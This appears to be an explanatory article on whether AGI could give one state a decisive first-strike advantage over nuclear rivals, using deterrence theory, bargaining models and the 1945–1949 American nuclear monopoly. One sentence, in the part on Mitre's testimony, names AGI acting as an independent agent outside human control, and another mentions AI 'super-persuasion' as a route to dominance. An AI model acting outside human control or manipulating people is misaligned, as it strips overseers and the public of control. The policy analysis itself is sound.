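# Could a transformative technology give one state a decisive first-strike advantage, and what would that do to arms races?

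## What is a decisive first-strike advantage?

A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy a rival's ability to hit back. A state has a decisive first-strike advantage if it could carry out such an attack and expect little or no retaliation. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons early in the Cold War, and the nuclear powers have since spent heavily to deny one another that advantage. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the subject. Some researchers, company heads and officials expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and soon afterwards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in all strategically important fields. A state that had such systems well before its rivals might find a way to disarm those rivals, or to dominate them without disarming them. Scholars disagree about whether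 this is possible, but governments may act on the fear of it even if it isn't.

### Deterrence by retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works when a state holds back from bombing another because the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities in return. The total number of weapons therefore matters less than the number that would survive an attack. The ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike is called second-strike capability, and when both sides have it, the result is mutual assured destruction. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states that want to impose their political preferences on less advanced ones.

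An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to rely on counterforce, which means attacking a rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says such an attack would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. Destroying most of them may not be enough. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the same interview, supposes an attack that works against 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. The remaining 5% could still do vast damage to the United States, and few leaders would risk a "splendid first strike" (the old term for a perfect one) unless they were certain it would work.

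Land missiles, submarines and bombers are vulnerable in different ways, which is the reason for keeping all three. A missile in a silo can launch within minutes and is protected by concrete, but any state with satellites knows where it is. A submarine is very hard to find at sea but an easy target in port. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back later, but they are exposed on the ground. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, report that Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025. The fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60, and Russia scattered many of its bombers to three other bases.

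To disarm a state with all three kinds of force, an attacker has to solve several unrelated problems at once. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, imagines the United States with a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. That one new weapon might have been enough to disarm the Soviet Union. The essay argues that technical progress has so far been slow enough for rivals to diversify their forces in time, but that AI could make it too fast.

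### Today's nuclear forces

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes usable warheads in storage.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
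| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

China's launcher count leaves out some 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

These forces differ in how exposed they are. About 970 of the deployed American warheads are on submarines. Russia has 892 on land missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases, so an attack that destroyed every Russian silo, missile truck and bomber would still leave around 700 warheads, minus any on submarines in port. China has 72 warheads for its submarines. The 5% remnant in the interview summary would be roughly 90 of Russia's deployed warheads, or 31 of China's entire stockpile. Either would be catastrophic for the country it hit, but China has much less margin, and most of the recent worry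 about disarming strikes concerns China.

China has traditionally accepted some of that exposure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes China's strategy as "assured retaliation", with warheads and missiles stored apart in peacetime. This posture is changing. According to Pentagon assessments that Kristensen and Korda cite, China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and keeps submarines on near-continuous patrol. Its early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a system makes it possible to launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land, so that the warheads hit empty silos. Russia and the United States already hold nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert.

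These figures are all estimates, and they are becoming less reliable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and its data exchanges ended with it. *Current status*, from the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, puts Russia's deployed total at about 1,530, well below SIPRI's number. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Washington and Moscow could each now load several hundred stored warheads onto existing launchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) also gives 620 for China, with more in production. US intelligence thinks China may have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. A first strike using technology that arrives in the 2030s would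 therefore face more warheads than the table shows.

### Striking early and inventing early

A preemptive attack is a strike on an enemy whose own attack seems imminent. For example, a state might see on satellite images that a rival is fuelling its missiles, and bomb the launch sites that night. A preventive attack is a strike on a rival that the attacker expects to be stronger later. The imaginary American strike of the 1950s would have been preventive, because its purpose was to catch the Soviet Union before it could spread its forces, and no Soviet attack was imminent. The usual explanation for preventive attacks is a commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so its rivals do not trust the bargains it offers today.

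Writers on AI often confuse "preemptive" with "preventive". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and calls the sabotage "preemptive". "Preventive" is the better word, because the target would be a project that becomes dangerous only when it succeeds.

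People also confuse first-strike advantage with first-mover advantage. A first-mover advantage is the gain from developing a technology before others, whether or not anyone uses it in an attack. A country that automates its factories five years before its competitors has one. A first-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before the other side does, and it can exist even when neither side has better technology. If two countries park their air forces in the open on a few runways, either could destroy the other's planes in a surprise attack. These countries lack crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, so a false alarm could be enough to start a war.

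### Decisive strategic advantage

The broadest of these terms, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and Bostrom was thinking mainly of one held by a single AI project or by the AI itself. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online reading group through the chapter, and the participants disagreed about whether the American atomic bomb had met the standard in 1945. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more weapons while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

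A decisive advantage is hard to define partly because what it requires changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It adds that domination may require much more than destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

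More recent literature defines a decisive strategic advantage in a way that better suits states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), drawing on a forthcoming paper by Coates, defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely". In other words, one state has a large enough lead to get the outcomes it wants against all rivals and to keep that position. The definition no longer requires outright world domination, since a state could meet it through threats alone and leave every foreign government in place, as long as they obeyed. But it now explicitly requires the advantage to be permanent.

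Patell and Guest add that, against nuclear-armed rivals, the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level it regards as disastrous, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to be enough. Having to overcome "all rivals" adds to the difficulty, because nine states have nuclear weapons. A country that had disarmed one superpower would still face retaliation from the others, even Britain, which has one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads.

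### Three routes to it

The most direct route to a decisive first-strike advantage is to disarm a nuclear rival by destroying its weapons, blocking them in flight or cutting them off from command. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Whether any technology could do this is the most contested technical question in the debate.

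A state might instead dominate a rival below the nuclear threshold, without disabling its nuclear missiles. It would win by conventional force or cyberattack, keeping the stakes too low for the rival to start a nuclear war. Force may not even be necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether a project could achieve this dominance through disinformation and "super-persuasion". But the rival would still have its warheads, and as its losses grew, it might decide the stakes were high enough to use them.

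The remaining route is to outgrow everyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how one group could do this by automating AI research. Its AI systems would improve the next generation of AI systems, turning a small lead into a large one, and the group would convert that lead into economic and industrial strength and eventually into military strength. The 2014 reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement was too strict because a project could concentrate on a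 small but important part of the economy, such as the armed forces.

A large state needs less growth to match the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of world output could equal all the others combined by tripling its output, but only if theirs did not grow. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Wealth alone also does not stop a missile. Growth threatens a nuclear rival mainly by paying for capabilities such as better sensors and missile defences, which are part of the disarming route.

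### How the idea entered policy

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, asserts flatly that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, presented a more careful version of this claim to the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he wrote with a colleague, Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones.

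The first of the five problems is the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a system so good at finding holes in enemy cyberdefences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase borrows from nuclear strategy, but the strike would disable only the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. It would leave the enemy's nuclear-armed submarines untouched, so on its own it is an example of dominance below the nuclear threshold.

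The second problem, a systemic shift in national power, is in tension with the first. According to Mitre, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. AGI could change the contest between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass, and the gains would then go to the militaries best able to reorganise around it. If that history is a good guide, inventing the technology first gives a smaller advantage than talk of wonder weapons implies.

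Two other problems have little to do with rivalry between states: AGI might help non-experts make dangerous weapons, and it might act as an independent agent outside human control. The fifth problem is instability. States may fight over what they believe AGI will do, and Mitre warned that perceptions of its feasibility could become as critical as the technology itself. Mitre gave less cautious practical advice in a video that RAND published with the testimony, urging the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving AI to military operators and letting them experiment.

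Official statements have made stronger claims than the analysts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the talk of a race to sources that include the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither statement explains what winning would mean, or how the winner would overcome the other side's nuclear weapons.

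Chinese military researchers have been studying that second question with China as the potential target. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Researchers in those studies warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, and two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing think it could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has been dispersing its forces to protect them, and has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. AI can be only one reason for these steps, but they fit an old pattern that strategists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response.

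## Why would the prospect of such an advantage push states to race or to attack?

Fear alone can lead a government to race its rivals or attack them, even if it does not want conquest. Political scientists describe three ways this happens. The security dilemma leads states that are content with things as they are to build arms anyway. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack can lead a state to strike during a crisis, and the commitment problem can lead it to start a war years before its rival becomes dangerous.

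### Arming out of fear

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traced the dilemma to the lack of a world government that could enforce agreements. Bars on a window threaten only burglars, but a navy large enough to protect a country's own shipping can also cut off other countries' shipping, and its neighbours have to plan for that whatever its owner intends.

The article uses an example from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry. They all prefer stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after the rabbit. Similarly, every state might prefer that nobody build a weapon, but the worst outcome for each is to be the only one without it. If states would rather be the only one with the weapon, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side then does better by building the weapon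 regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had built it.

A technology that promised a decisive advantage would make it more valuable to be the only state that had it and more dangerous to be without it. Jervis thought the danger was the stronger motive, and gave the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and could do so even if they agreed about Soviet intentions.

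A British army memo of 1903 shows how this reasoning can go wrong. It compared the options for building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The memo therefore favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An argument for racing to AGI omits the same possibility if it compares only winning with losing.

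States often escape the dilemma by cooperating in small steps, so that a state that cheats gains little and its victim can stop cooperating. A race for a permanent advantage offers no such protection, because the loser may never be able to respond.

How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and Jervis distinguished two effects of this. An arms race depends mainly on how much a state must spend to offset its rival's attacking forces. If it can offset $10 billion of them by spending $5 billion, each reaction is smaller than the one before and the race dies down. If it must spend $20 billion, the reactions grow. Crisis stability depends mainly on whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

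By this measure, nuclear weapons work like a very strong defence, even though nobody can stop a nuclear attack. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and either superpower could offset the other's spending on a first strike by spending much less itself. If a new technology made disarming strikes feasible, states would have to spend heavily to stay safe, and waiting would put them in danger of being disarmed first.

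The security dilemma nearly disappears if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because states can then protect themselves without frightening anyone. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart, since a data centre that trains a system to defend computer networks could also train one to attack them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

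### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defence.

A simple calculation shows how likely an enemy attack must seem before a state does better by striking first. Suppose the state loses *a* if it strikes first, because some of the victim's weapons survive and hit back. It loses *b* if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *P*, its expected loss from waiting is *P* × *b*, while striking brings a certain loss of *a*. Waiting is better only if *P* is below *a*/*b*.

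Let *b* be 100 and *a* be 60. The state should then wait unless it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to attack. If new sensors and missile defences cut *a* to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. A state that sees a 30% chance of attack would have waited before, but now it has a reason to attack first, even though its rival's actions and intentions haven't changed.

Secure retaliation weakens the incentive to strike first. If the victim can always hit back with full force, a state that strikes first ends up almost as badly off as one that is struck. With *a* at 95, a state would have to be 95% sure of an attack before it gained anything by striking first. Schelling concluded that a balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

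*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) found that, between two fully rational players, fear of attack does not feed on itself as each side reacts to the other's reaction. In Schelling's example, each player gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack together and −0.5 if the other attacks by surprise. Each might also attack when it shouldn't, by accident or out of irrationality, and both know how likely this is. If the chance is 20% on each side, a policy of holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50%, with no gradual spiral before it. Fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack any more likely until the chance passes that point, when war becomes certain.

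One dangerous side is enough to cause a war. If one side has an 80% chance of attacking irrationally and the other only 20%, the safer side has to attack in self-defence, and its opponent, knowing this, attacks too. A technology that only one state has could have the same effect. Suppose it lowers that state's threshold for striking first to a 20% chance of being attacked. If the state puts the chance at 25%, it should strike. A weaker rival that can work this out will expect an attack, and may strike first even if its own threshold is 90%.

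Warning systems bring back the gradual spiral. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given amount of money, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid will respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Schelling showed that both could be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but that such a deal would be hard to enforce because neither side can observe how long the other will wait to be sure. States whose forces can now launch on warning face this problem.

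### The commitment problem

War destroys things, so there should always be some division of what is at stake that both sides prefer to fighting. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, its rival could hand over roughly 80% of the prize and spare them both the damage. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway: they may hide information from each other, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to superintelligence and finds the lack of trust more dangerous.

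In Fearon's simplest case, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a fair gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can prove that he won't shoot. Repeated encounters don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

The same problem can rule out any stable bargain between states. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, each side can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so each must get at least 0.6 from peace. Together they need 1.2, but only 1 is available. If attacking first gives only a 55% chance, each side needs 0.45, which leaves 0.1 to spare. In general, no peaceful bargain is stable once the advantage of going first (70% minus 30% in the first example) is larger than the combined costs of war. Fearon doubted that this extreme had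 ever caused a war by itself, since Europe's leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preemptive and preventive wars have the same cause. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the states would save by avoiding war. In the preemptive case, a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power in the rival's favour. In the preventive case, the shift comes more slowly, from economic growth or a new weapon.

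Take a declining state D and a rising state R, which have to divide something worth 1 in every period. D does better by attacking now if

p − c_D > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c_R)

- p is D's chance of winning a war today, and p′ is its chance after power has shifted.
- c_D and c_R are what a war would cost D and R, as shares of what is at stake.
- δ is the weight D gives to the future, between 0 and 1. The present gets the remaining 1 − δ.

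The left side is what D can expect from fighting today, and the right side is the most it can get from peace. R can give D everything in the present period, which is worth 1 − δ. After the shift, R could get 1 − p′ − c_R by fighting and cannot credibly promise to take less, so D can keep at most p′ + c_R.

In the table, R's cost of war is always 0.1.

| | D's value from fighting now | D's value from the best peace | Does war pay? |
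|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall from 60% to 10%; c_D = 0.1, δ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Odds fall only to 45% | 0.5 | 0.595 | No |
| Odds fall to 10%, but war costs D 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 | No |
| Odds fall to 10%, but δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |

With the costs and discounting in the first row, war is worthwhile for D if its odds will fall below about 34%. An ordinary decline would not lower them that far, but the decline that a decisive technology could cause would.

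In the second row, D prefers peace only because the calculation assumes that D sets the terms and keeps everything R doesn't insist on. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms and leaves the declining state only what it could get by fighting, p′ − c_D. The best peace in the second row is then worth 0.415 to D, so D does better by going to war.

Secure retaliation removes the motive to attack by raising c_D, D's losses from war as a share of what is at stake. In the first row, war would no longer be worth starting if D's losses exceeded about a third of the stakes. But the same number of destroyed cities is a smaller share when the stakes are higher. Patell and Guest warn that governments might accept the risk of nuclear war if they thought their country would otherwise lose its independence. The threat of retaliation therefore protects a rising state less when its rivals expect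 it to become overwhelmingly strong.

The inequality can hold even if R is not hostile. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion, so friendly assurances do little to help. Patell and Guest describe two problems with promises by a state that may be about to gain a decisive advantage. A penalty large enough to bind it today might be trivial once it is far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take over or because great power tempts the old ones.

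A state that is falling behind can try to catch up instead of attacking. If it succeeds, its odds of winning a war never collapse and it has no reason to attack. But its programme now threatens to overtake the leader, which must then weigh attacking now against fighting later at worse odds. The commitment problem can therefore produce a race as well as a war, and a faster race makes larger and more sudden shifts of power possible.

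### Hidden programmes and mistaken beliefs

The table assumes that both sides know how far power will shift. In reality they have to guess, and they can't rely on what the other side tells them, because a state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal or hide it to protect a plan. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Japanese leaders knew that their forces were better than Russia believed, but they could not expect the Russians to take their word, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with an AI project faces a similar problem, since the most convincing proof of what a system can do may also help a rival copy it or defend against it.

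Secrecy is central to Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's theory of war in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They point out that most large, rapid shifts of power come from a decision to build weapons, and that a rival can threaten to attack a state that makes this decision. If everyone could see the programme, the threat would deter the state from building, and there would be no war. But a state that thinks it can hide its programme may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. Knowing this, the rival may attack without good evidence that any programme exists. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

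They also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't building anything. Suppose, using the numbers from the table, that D is unsure whether R has a secret programme. If the programme is real, D's odds will fall from 60% to 10%, and if it isn't, they will stay at 60%. D should attack if it thinks the programme is more than about 51% likely to exist. If a better method of attack halves D's losses from war to 0.05, the threshold drops to 40%. It is then worth D's while to attack on weaker evidence, which is more often wrong.

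These numbers are all leaders' estimates. If D's government wrongly believes that its odds are about to collapse, it has the same reason to attack as if the belief were true. Jervis observed that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, and that before 1914 most of them expected attackers to win quickly. Trench warfare soon proved them wrong. According to Rendall and colleagues, unjustified worries about a disarming strike could likewise make states quick to attack in a crisis over AI. So a government can make its own country less safe by boasting of a future advantage, even if it never gains one.

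Doubt can also restrain a rival. Patell and Guest note that an adversary might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to crush other countries. Suppose the adversary gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%, far below the 51% that would justify an attack in the example. This is a good reason to expect no preventive war over AI while the evidence remains thin, but it weakens with each sign that one country is pulling away.

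### Objections

Purely preventive wars seem to be rare. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. Fearon's reading of 1914 is close to Levy's. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on Fearon's theory, adds that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out depends partly on chance.

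Preventive wars are rare, as the theory predicts. A state gains from attacking only when the expected shift in power is large and fast relative to what it would lose by fighting, and few shifts have been like that. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the threat of preventive attack has also stopped some states from seeking such an advantage, and those cases don't appear in a count of wars. The historical record is therefore good evidence that ordinary decline seldom leads to war, but weaker evidence about a technology that could cut a rival's odds from 60% to 10% within a year or two.

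Another objection is that leaders care more about the present than the model assumes. An attack brings immediate losses, while its benefits may come after the leader has left office. The last row of the table shows how much this can matter. With the other numbers as in the first row, D attacks only if the future gets a weight of at least 62.5%. A leader who discounts the future by 10% a year gives a weight of about 66% to everything more than four years away but only 59% to everything more than five years away, and so would not start a war today over a shift five years off.

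But the leader could wait four years and attack then, when the shift was only a year away, so discounting may postpone the war without preventing it. Waiting is safest when everyone can see the shift coming, as with a shipyard that needs several years to finish a fleet. If AI progress were sudden or secret, a leader might attack early for fear of missing the last chance to act.

For a declining state, building more weapons is often a better choice than attacking. Schelling gave an example in which an arms build-up makes both sides safer. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after a first strike, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Quadrupling the defender's force therefore means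 the attacker needs about twelve times as many missiles.

Building extra missiles helps protect a state against a first strike because the attacker has to destroy them one at a time. A weapon that disabled all of them together, for example by cutting them off from command, would make the extra missiles useless. The defender would then need a different remedy, such as better communications, and might not know which one until it was too late.

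Arming also costs money every year, and Powell pointed out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose the declining state in the table could keep its odds at 60% by spending more on arms. Peace would be worth 0.73 to it before the extra spending, compared with 0.5 for war. It should therefore buy the arms if they cost less than 0.23 per period, nearly a quarter of everything in dispute. On these numbers, arming is usually better than attacking, except in a race where each improvement costs the leader much less than it costs the other state to counter.

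Finally, a declining state can look for allies. Jervis thought states could hardly feel safe together unless they expected help, since few countries can hold off several neighbours alone. Nuclear-armed allies are the most useful, since they could retaliate on the declining state's behalf. Allies without nuclear weapons would help less against a state whose technology could defeat all its rivals together. A state that fears a quick war also has to recruit its allies in peacetime, because there will be no time once the fighting starts. Jervis expected this to divide the world into two hostile camps and increase the tension between them.

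## Have states used a decisive weapons lead, or attacked to prevent one?

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In August 1945 it used nuclear weapons on two cities in Japan, which was already losing the war and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It did not attack the Soviet Union, its main rival, over the next four years, although American leaders expected the Soviets to build a bomb eventually. The commitment problem should have given the United States a strong motive to attack before that happened. Since then, other governments have faced a smaller version of the same choice when a hostile state was trying to get nuclear weapons. Some attacked, and others planned attacks but did not carry them out.

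### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The monopoly began with very few bombs. The US Department of Energy published the official yearly counts in 1993. Gartner's counts in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher.

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count of weapons | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Their total yield, in megatons | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 4.19 |
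| Gartner's count | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

The official series is safer to rely on because it comes from the department responsible for making the weapons. On either count, the arsenal was tiny compared with its 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads, a figure from the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Even the official numbers overstate the early arsenal's readiness. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled.

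American planners doubted that atomic weapons could win a war. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up a committee to study what an atomic air offensive would achieve. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee reported in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win the war. It expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but it also expected the Soviet army to remain able to overrun Western Europe. The Joint Chiefs then included the finding in their emergency war plan, Offtackle. At the end of 1948, the United States had too few bombs to drop one on each of the seventy cities.

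Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, argued soon after the war that a realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged Western governments in 1948 to force a settlement while only they had the bomb. Unlike Groves, Russell and Churchill hoped that Stalin would give way to an ultimatum, which would work only if he believed that war would follow a refusal.

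The idea of preventive war was common in the armed forces, though officers rarely stated it openly. The historian Gian Gentile explains that it offended a strong American belief that the country never strikes first, so military leaders were often cryptic when they advocated it. Those who spoke plainly got into trouble. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

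In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester lays out these men's argument that a war fought in the 1940s with a few crude atomic bombs, though terrible, might have prevented a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Quester objects to the assumption that the United States would "of course" never have considered such a war. Blackwell writes in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the book, that Quester works through nearly every hypothesis about why Washington did not preserve its monopoly by threats or by war.

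### Why Truman and Eisenhower declined

The simplest explanation for why the United States did not attack while it had a nuclear monopoly is that it had too few bombs. With 13 bombs, or even 50, it could have devastated several Soviet cities but could not have disarmed or occupied a country that size. Because the Soviet Union had no nuclear arsenal yet, a preventive attack would have had to destroy laboratories and reactors, including some that American intelligence had not located, and then keep the Soviets from ever rebuilding them.

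The Soviet Union could have retaliated without nuclear weapons because its army was in the middle of Germany, facing weak Western forces. If the United States had attacked, it would probably have lost its European allies, at least for a time. Moscow could therefore threaten Western European cities to deter an American attack, much as it could later threaten American cities.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon has released, puts more weight on morality, arguing that the main restraint was probably a strong American aversion to starting wars. This aversion would have made an unprovoked attack hard to justify to Congress, to allies and to the soldiers who had just come home. It did not extend to bombing cities, which the United States had already done in Germany and Japan. The paper also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer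 than Hitler, which made a preventive war seem less necessary.

All these reasons applied during the years of the monopoly, so we cannot tell from those years which of them would have been enough alone. The early 1950s are slightly more informative, because by then the United States had plenty of bombs. It had 299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952, and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could strike America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling weapons into harbours. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that many officials in this period saw American nuclear superiority as a "wasting asset", which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He found that officials in Washington discussed preventive war for several years, and much more seriously than earlier historians had assumed.

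In 1950, the National Security Council considered a first strike on the Soviet Union in NSC-68, the paper that called for a large American rearmament. NSC-68 rejected a first strike partly because Americans would find it repugnant. It also argued that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. Truman approved the paper's conclusions that autumn.

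Dwight Eisenhower privately considered whether the United States should start a preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the country into war or dictatorship. If so, he asked, did the government have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment? Half a century later, Powell put the same argument about the cost of permanent deterrence into a model. Eisenhower eventually rejected the idea. He asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and in 1954 his administration formally ruled out preventive war.

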